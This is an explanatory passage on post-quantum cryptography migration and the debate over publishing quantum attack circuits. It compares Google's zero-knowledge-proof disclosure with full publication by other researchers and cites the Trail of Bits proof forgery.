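Key exchange should usually be replaced first. If a message sent in 2027 has to stay secret for ten years, its encryption must withstand the machines of 2037. Forging a signature requires a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so it is generally enough to replace signatures before such machines exist. Bitcoin's signatures are still difficult to replace. Developers can add a post-quantum scheme, but owners have to move their coins to it, and nobody can do that for coins whose private keys are lost.

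### Should researchers publish circuits like this?

Gu and colleagues released their circuits in full, with the code to test them. Google had chosen the opposite course for its secp256k1 circuits in March 2026, and published only a zero-knowledge proof that they exist. It had published its earlier work on quantum attacks in full, according to Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*. (Succinct made the software that Google used for the proof.)

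According to Symbolic Software (2026), a checking program runs the secret circuit on 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs. A standard cryptographic method fixes these inputs, so Google couldn't choose them freely. Succinct's SP1 software runs the checking program and produces a short proof that the circuit passed and is no larger than claimed.

The proof covers only what the program tests. Passing 9,024 random tests puts the failure rate below 0.033% at 95% confidence, or below about 1% by the much stricter standard that Khattar and colleagues use to rule out repeated attempts.

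It also depends on the program having no bugs. Two weeks after Google's paper, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that it had a circuit better than Google's on every count, though it had no such circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the company exploited several faults in Google's code. Google fixed them, and its scientific claims were unaffected. A forgery like this would have been pointless with a published circuit, because readers could have counted the gates themselves.

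In a passage of its paper that Succinct quotes, Google argues for secrecy because hostile actors could turn detailed designs into weapons. The public can still learn from a proof how large a dangerous machine would have to be, which is the warning it needs. Google was also concerned about needless alarm, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, and tried to limit it by explaining which parts of blockchains are immune to quantum attacks. PostQuantum reports that Google also spoke to the US government before publishing and urged other research teams to disclose their results in a similar way. Gu and colleagues did not follow Google's example.

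Gidney, who helped write Google's paper, says such secrets don't last because attack circuits use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as other quantum circuits. Hiding an improvement to an attack circuit therefore means hiding it in other circuits too. The team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". Outsiders had reproduced and improved the circuits by early June, about two months later, according to PostQuantum.

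Two months of secrecy prevents little harm in this case, because no attacker can run the circuits yet and replacing elliptic curves across the internet takes years. The same delay is useful for an ordinary software flaw, which a company can often fix in that time.

Publication also has clear benefits. A reader's question led Luo and colleagues to correct their gate count, and Guang and colleagues could build on a contest circuit because it was public. Automated search further weakens the case for secrecy. Other teams can use even qubit and gate counts alone, such as Google's, as a target, and can now have a language model with an evaluator look for a circuit that reaches it.

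Withholding Claude's circuit would have protected almost nothing, because a public contest already had an entry that used fewer qubits and fewer gates. Secrecy is easier to justify for an attack that works on existing computers, since publishing it could cause immediate harm.
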